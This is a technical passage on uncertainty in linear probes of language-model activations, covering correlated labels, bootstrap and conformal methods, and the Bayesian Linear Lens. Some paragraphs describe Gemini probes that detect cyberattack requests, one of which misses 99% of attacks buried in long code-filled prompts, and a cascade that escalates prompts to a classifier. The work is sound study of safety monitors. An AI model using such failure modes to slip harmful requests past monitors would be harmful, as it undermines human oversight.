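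Training length can affect the compute a probe needs as much as the choice of method. Voita and Titov trained their variational probes for 200 epochs, because pruning needs long training, and stopped their standard probes after four epochs in a row without improvement on held-out data. Immer and colleagues trained each architecture for 500 epochs and recomputed the curvature after every epoch to tune the prior. This meant computing the Kronecker matrices 500 times, though each computation is much smaller with BERT's 768 coordinates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained each kind of probe for 1,000 epochs from each of 100 random seeds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). For a linear probe of the size in the table, computing a full covariance would add about 1% to the compute used for that training.

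Running a network with eight billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, far more than the roughly 17 million per label that the full covariance needs. Moving the data can also take more resources than the arithmetic. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fitted in memory, and training took 22 times the resources it did on short prompts.

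### Words from the same sentence

The posteriors in this report multiply the probabilities of the labels, which is correct only if the labels are independent for a given probe. Immer et al. and Wang et al. both state this assumption. Labels in running text usually violate it, because the words of a sentence share a topic, a style and an annotator.

Voita and Titov's control-task experiments used 950,028 tagged words from 39,832 sentences, or about 24 words per sentence. If the probe's errors on any two words of the same sentence have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average error is 1 + 0.1(m − 1) times what it would be if the errors were independent, where m is the number of words per sentence. That factor is 3.3 here, so the 950,028 words carry about as much information as 289,000 independent ones. A posterior that treats the words as independent therefore has a standard deviation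 that is too small by a factor of √3.3, or 1.8.

This factor applies to the bias term and to any coordinate that stays constant within a sentence, such as one encoding the topic. For other coordinates, one multiplies the correlation of the errors by the correlation of the coordinate's values within a sentence, so a coordinate that varies independently from word to word needs no correction.

On a large treebank, the posterior is often so narrow that a factor of 1.8 changes little, but on a small dataset that factor can decide the result. In the earlier example with one weight and 100 labelled words, the estimate was 2.5 standard errors from zero, and a prior width of 1 gave a Bayes factor of 2.2 in favour of encoding. If those words came from about four sentences with the same correlation, they would carry only as much information as 30 independent words. The estimate would then be 1.4 standard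 errors from zero, and the Bayes factor would fall to 0.45, which is evidence against encoding.

Codelengths remain correct for the labels they encode, since a message of 85 kilobits transmits the 950,028 labels whether or not they are independent. But researchers want to know about the language in general, and the codelength for one set of sentences doesn't measure how much the result would change with another set.

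One remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power τ below 1:

p_τ(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^τ p(w)

With τ = 1/3.3 = 0.30, each label counts as 0.30 of a label, and the posterior becomes 1.8 times as wide wherever the labels outweigh the prior. The MAP estimate is the same as it would be with weight decay 3.3 times as strong. A researcher can calculate τ from the correlation, as here, or pick the value that best predicts the labels of held-out sentences. But a single τ also widens the posterior for coordinates that needed no correction.

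Grouped resampling avoids this problem. The researcher draws whole sentences with replacement, refits the probe on each sample and measures how much each weight changes. Several recent studies of language models group their data in a similar way. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses a cluster bootstrap because drawing pairs one by one would make the resamples too alike and the intervals too narrow. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimates a sentiment direction from each half of the data and keeps both messages about a topic in the same half. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) resamples paragraphs that share some sentences and notes that its intervals are somewhat narrower than independent paragraphs would give.

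A probe direction fitted to resampled data is closer to the original direction than two independent estimates would be to each other. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) resampled its data 200 times and compared each new probe direction with the one from the full data. The average cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in the other ten, where the study calls the directions stable. If errors from different samples are perpendicular, as they nearly are in high dimensions, a similarity of 0.80 to the full-data direction corresponds to about 0.80², or 0.64, between directions from two fresh samples, which is an angle of about 50 degrees.

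### Wrong labels and unsuitable probes

If labels contain a systematic mistake, adding more of them narrows the posterior around a probe that reproduces the mistake. *From Signals to Transfer* compared three automatic ways of labelling answers from Qwen3-8B and found that the choice affected how well probes predicted whether an answer was correct. One method, Rouge, counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so it can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Training on labels from another language model, which judged the meaning of each answer, gave the highest AUROC. A posterior fitted to the Rouge labels could be very narrow and still describe a probe that detects shared words rather than correctness.

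Random labeling mistakes lower the measured information. If annotators mislabel 5% of the examples of a balanced yes-or-no property, a representation that encodes the property perfectly has only 0.71 bits of information about the labels, instead of 1 bit. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would only confirm the value of 0.71.

When no probe in the family matches the true relation, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting probe in the family, even though that probe is wrong. In the earlier example where the label records whether two coordinates differ, the best linear probe has weights of zero. With 10,000 labels, a linear regression gives each weight a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 around zero. GPP is also linear, so with many labels its judged probability would approach 0.5 for every input. Its epistemic uncertainty would be low and its aleatory uncertainty high,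 so the concept would look fuzzy even though the two coordinates fully determine the label.

The posterior's width can also be wrong. Suppose a coordinate r has a standard normal distribution and the noise in the label t has variance r² instead of the constant 1 that the probe assumes. The average noise variance is still 1, but the noisiest examples also have the most influence on the weight. With N labels, the posterior variance is about 1/N, while the variance of the estimate across datasets is about 3/N, so the posterior standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 1.7. Refitting the probe on resampled pairs (r, t) gives roughly the right width, because resampling whole pairs preserves the relationship between the coordinate and the noise.

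An unsuitable probe can also seem adequate until the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages a linear score over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% when the attack was in a very long prompt filled with ordinary code. A probe that takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens missed 9% in the short prompts and 3% in the long ones. A posterior over the simple probe's weights would probably not have revealed this failure, because adding a short attack to a long prompt hardly changes its average activation.

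### Correlations that an approximation drops

The methods in several rows of the cost table store one variance per weight and ignore correlations between weights. The two-neuron example from the previous section, where each weight had a mean of 0.40, shows how this can change a conclusion.

| Quantity | Exact standard deviation | Diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of neuron 1 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
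| Sum of the two weights | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Difference between the weights | 1.35 | 0.14 |

With the diagonal approximation, the weight of neuron 1 appears to be four standard deviations above zero, but the exact posterior gives it a 28% chance of being negative. The best variational posterior with independent Gaussians has the same variances as the diagonal approximation. Accuracy on ordinary words wouldn't reveal the problem, because the prediction for a word with activations (1, 1) depends on the sum of the weights, where the error is small.

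Immer and colleagues used a diagonal approximation for automatic relevance determination, even though that method concerns individual weights, where the approximation is least reliable. Their main comparison used the Kronecker form, which keeps the correlations between inputs.

Dropping the correlations can also affect predictions. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) samples from a Laplace posterior with full covariance because earlier work on fine-tuned language models found this approach more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives, including a diagonal covariance.

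### The Bayesian Linear Lens

The best-documented Bayesian study of activations in recent language models is by Dakhmouche and colleagues, who call their method the Bayesian Linear Lens. It predicts whether the network will correctly answer a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used 99,842 questions to train the regressions that predict each layer's activations, and about 14,000 others for the evaluation.

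The table gives the AUROC for four models. Each method below the top row combines its own features with the model's top probability. "Regression without a prior" is the same as the Bayesian version except for the prior, and "Mean and variance only" doesn't use the previous layer.

| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability | 0.8089 | 0.6498 | 0.7905 | 0.7430 |
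| Raw activations | 0.8112 | 0.8289 | 0.7947 | 0.7694 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.8119 | 0.8291 | 0.7948 | 0.7700 |
| Regression without a prior | 0.8124 | 0.8297 | 0.7943 | 0.7723 |
| Mean and variance only | 0.8121 | 0.8289 | 0.7964 | 0.7725 |

On Qwen3-8B, the Bayesian method scored 0.0002 higher than the raw activations and 0.0006 lower than the regression without a prior. The standard deviation of these scores across five parts of the data was 0.0015 to 0.0029, so neither difference means much. On Ministral-8B, no method was significantly better than the top probability.

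The prior had almost no effect here. Dakhmouche and colleagues reduced the previous layer's activations to 16 numbers before fitting each regression. If the model got even a tenth of the training questions wrong, about 10,000 examples remained for fitting 16 weights and an intercept. With that many examples, a prior as wide as the noise pulls a typical weight towards zero by only about 0.01%. The published scores for the Bayesian and ordinary versions also differed by at most 0.0001 on all four models when the features came from only the correct-answer regressions or only the wrong-answer ones.

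The Bayesian version isn't clearly better calibrated either. On Qwen3-8B, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.258 for the model's top probability, 0.033 for the raw activations, 0.031 for the Bayesian features and 0.029 for the regression without a prior. After a standard correction that maps each confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level, the top probability had the lowest error, 0.013.

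The method's last step is an ordinary logistic regression that turns the features into a prediction. It gives a point estimate, so the study never tested a posterior over the probe that predicts correctness. For open-ended questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues replaced the Bayesian regressions with a sparse probe on the activations to save memory and compute. That probe reached an AUROC of 0.896 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

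### Error bars from 100 seeds

Many studies of current models report error bars without computing a posterior. These can have very different meanings, depending on what the researchers varied.

| Method | What changes between repeats | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a posterior | The probe's weights, as far as the prior and labels allow | The data, the prior and the probe family |
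| Refitting on resampled examples | The training examples | The penalty and the probe family |
| Bootstrap over seeds | The starting weights and which seed wins | The training and test data |
| Resampling test predictions | The test examples | The fitted probe |

Kramár and colleagues used a bootstrap over seeds for their probes. They trained each design from 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest loss on validation data and reported its loss on test data. An ordinary bootstrap over the 100 results would work badly, because a resample includes the best seed 63% of the time and then gives the same test loss again. They smoothed the results instead:

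1. Collect the validation and test loss of every seed, leaving out failed runs.
2. Fit a smooth two-dimensional distribution to these pairs.
3. Draw as many artificial pairs from it as there were seeds, and record the test loss of the pair with the lowest validation loss.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded losses.

The interval shows how much the test loss might change if someone trained with another 100 seeds on the same data and again picked the best. For the language models they compared with the probes, Kramár and colleagues instead calculated the noise due to the limited number of test prompts. They state this difference clearly, but both kinds of error bar appear in the same graph, where a reader could easily confuse them.

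The probe intervals leave out test-set noise, which isn't always small. On harmless multi-turn conversations about security, all the reported false-alarm rates are multiples of 1.64%, which suggests that the test set has 61 conversations. The selected probe's rate of 11.48% would then mean seven false alarms, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%. This test set has a low weight in the overall score, but anyone who cares about false alarms in such conversations would need the wider interval.

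Varying the seed also reveals little about a linear probe, because its training loss with weight decay has a single minimum. Fully trained probes are therefore the same for every seed, even with ten labels. In the Gemini experiments, the simple averaging probe had a test loss of 0.064 with a typical seed and 0.061 with the best possible one. For one of the more complex designs, the corresponding losses were 0.076 and 0.022. Across designs, picking the best seed on validation data lowered the loss by a median of 0.003, while moving from the averaging probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

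For probes with hidden layers, training with different seeds captures some uncertainty that a Laplace approximation misses, because the seeds can end at different peaks of the posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites work that treats networks trained from different seeds as good samples from the posterior. Kramár and colleagues kept one probe out of every hundred they trained, so averaging the predictions of all 100 would need no further training. They estimate that a probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much as a language-model classifier, so running all 100 would cost less than a hundredth as much as the classifier.

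The same 2025 paper traces a connection between the bootstrap and Bayesian inference to Donald Rubin in 1981. Rubin's version puts a prior on the data instead of on the parameters, which explains a weakness of resampling when labels are scarce. In the four-word example from the start of the report, every word had a second coordinate of zero. Every resample therefore sets the second weight to zero, so its bootstrap standard deviation is 0, while its posterior standard deviation is 1. The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty about a direction in which the data never vary. With 1,000 labels and 4,096 coordinates, there are at least 3,096 such directions.

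### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the researcher reports a set of tags rather than a single one. The set should contain the true tag with a chosen probability, say 90%, and this guarantee doesn't depend on the probe being right.

1. Set aside n labelled words that played no part in training. Give each a score of 1 − q(t | r), where t is its true tag, so that a high score means a bad prediction.
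2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold. With n = 20, this is the 19th.
3. For a new word, report every tag whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new word and the 20 others are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 21 is equally probable, the new word's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The set then contains the true tag with probability at least 19/21, or about 90.5%. This holds even if the probe is badly wrong, though a bad probe leads to larger sets.

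The guarantee holds only on average over all words. If 80% of words belong to common classes with 95% coverage, the rare classes can have only 70% coverage and the average is still 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) found this kind of shortfall in transformer language models, for example on the "unacceptable" sentences in a test of grammaticality. It also found that no method reached the intended coverage when the examples were not exchangeable. Words from the same sentence also violate exchangeability, unless the researcher groups them.

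A set such as {noun, verb} also doesn't show whether the word is ambiguous or the probe had too few labels. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) studies this question by comparing conformal uncertainty with Bayesian and ensemble methods. Its language-model test freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The conformal method, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, an ensemble and several simpler scores then rank the same 200 questions by how likely the model is to be wrong. According to the paper, the comparison isn't entirely fair because some of the scores come from a separately trained model to save compute.

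A test of 200 questions can detect only large differences. If half of the questions are answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03. The differences between Bayesian and ordinary features in the Bayesian Linear Lens were well under a tenth of that standard error.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by using the posterior predictive as q(t | r) in the steps above. The conformal threshold then corrects the coverage if the posterior is too narrow, and the posterior still shows which weights and directions are uncertain.

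### When the posterior changes the answer

For a linear regression with d uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates, N labels and a very wide prior, the average epistemic variance of a prediction, as a share of the noise variance, is

d / (N − d − 1)

With 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 labels, this ratio is 0.04, so epistemic uncertainty widens a typical prediction by 2%. With 10,000 labels, the ratio is 0.69 and the prediction is 30% wider. In the Bayesian Linear Lens, which has 17 parameters and perhaps 10,000 examples, the ratio is 0.002. Dependence between examples raises these figures, by a factor of up to 3.3 in the sentence example. The formula applies only when there are more labels than coordinates.

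A posterior adds little to a linear probe's predictions when the probe has 20 or more independent labels per coordinate, or when a researcher only wants to rank examples. *From Signals to Transfer* found that probes for correctness came close to their best AUROC with 128 to 256 labels, far fewer than the number of coordinates. But so few labels give no information about most directions, and the probe's confidence in an unfamiliar answer then depends largely on the prior.

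A posterior is worth computing at these label counts if someone will use its probabilities directly or to choose which examples to label next. For claims about weights, such as "this neuron encodes tense" or "this direction carries no information", it can be worth computing even with far more labels, because near-duplicate neurons can leave individual weights uncertain. Supporting such claims requires the full posterior covariance and, if the examples come in groups, a grouped bootstrap to check the posterior's width.

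Posterior uncertainty could help decide which prompts a probe should pass to a language model, though nobody appears to have tested this with the Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues built a system that uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and passes the prompts in between to a language model, about 8% of the total in their best combination. An unfamiliar prompt with an extreme score therefore never reaches the language model. Averaging over the posterior would pull that score towards the middle, so the system would pass the prompt on. For a linear probe with 4,096 coordinates, computing the variance rᵀΣr takes about 34 million operations, thousands of times as many as the probe's own prediction, but only about 0.2% of what an eight-billion-parameter model needs for one token.
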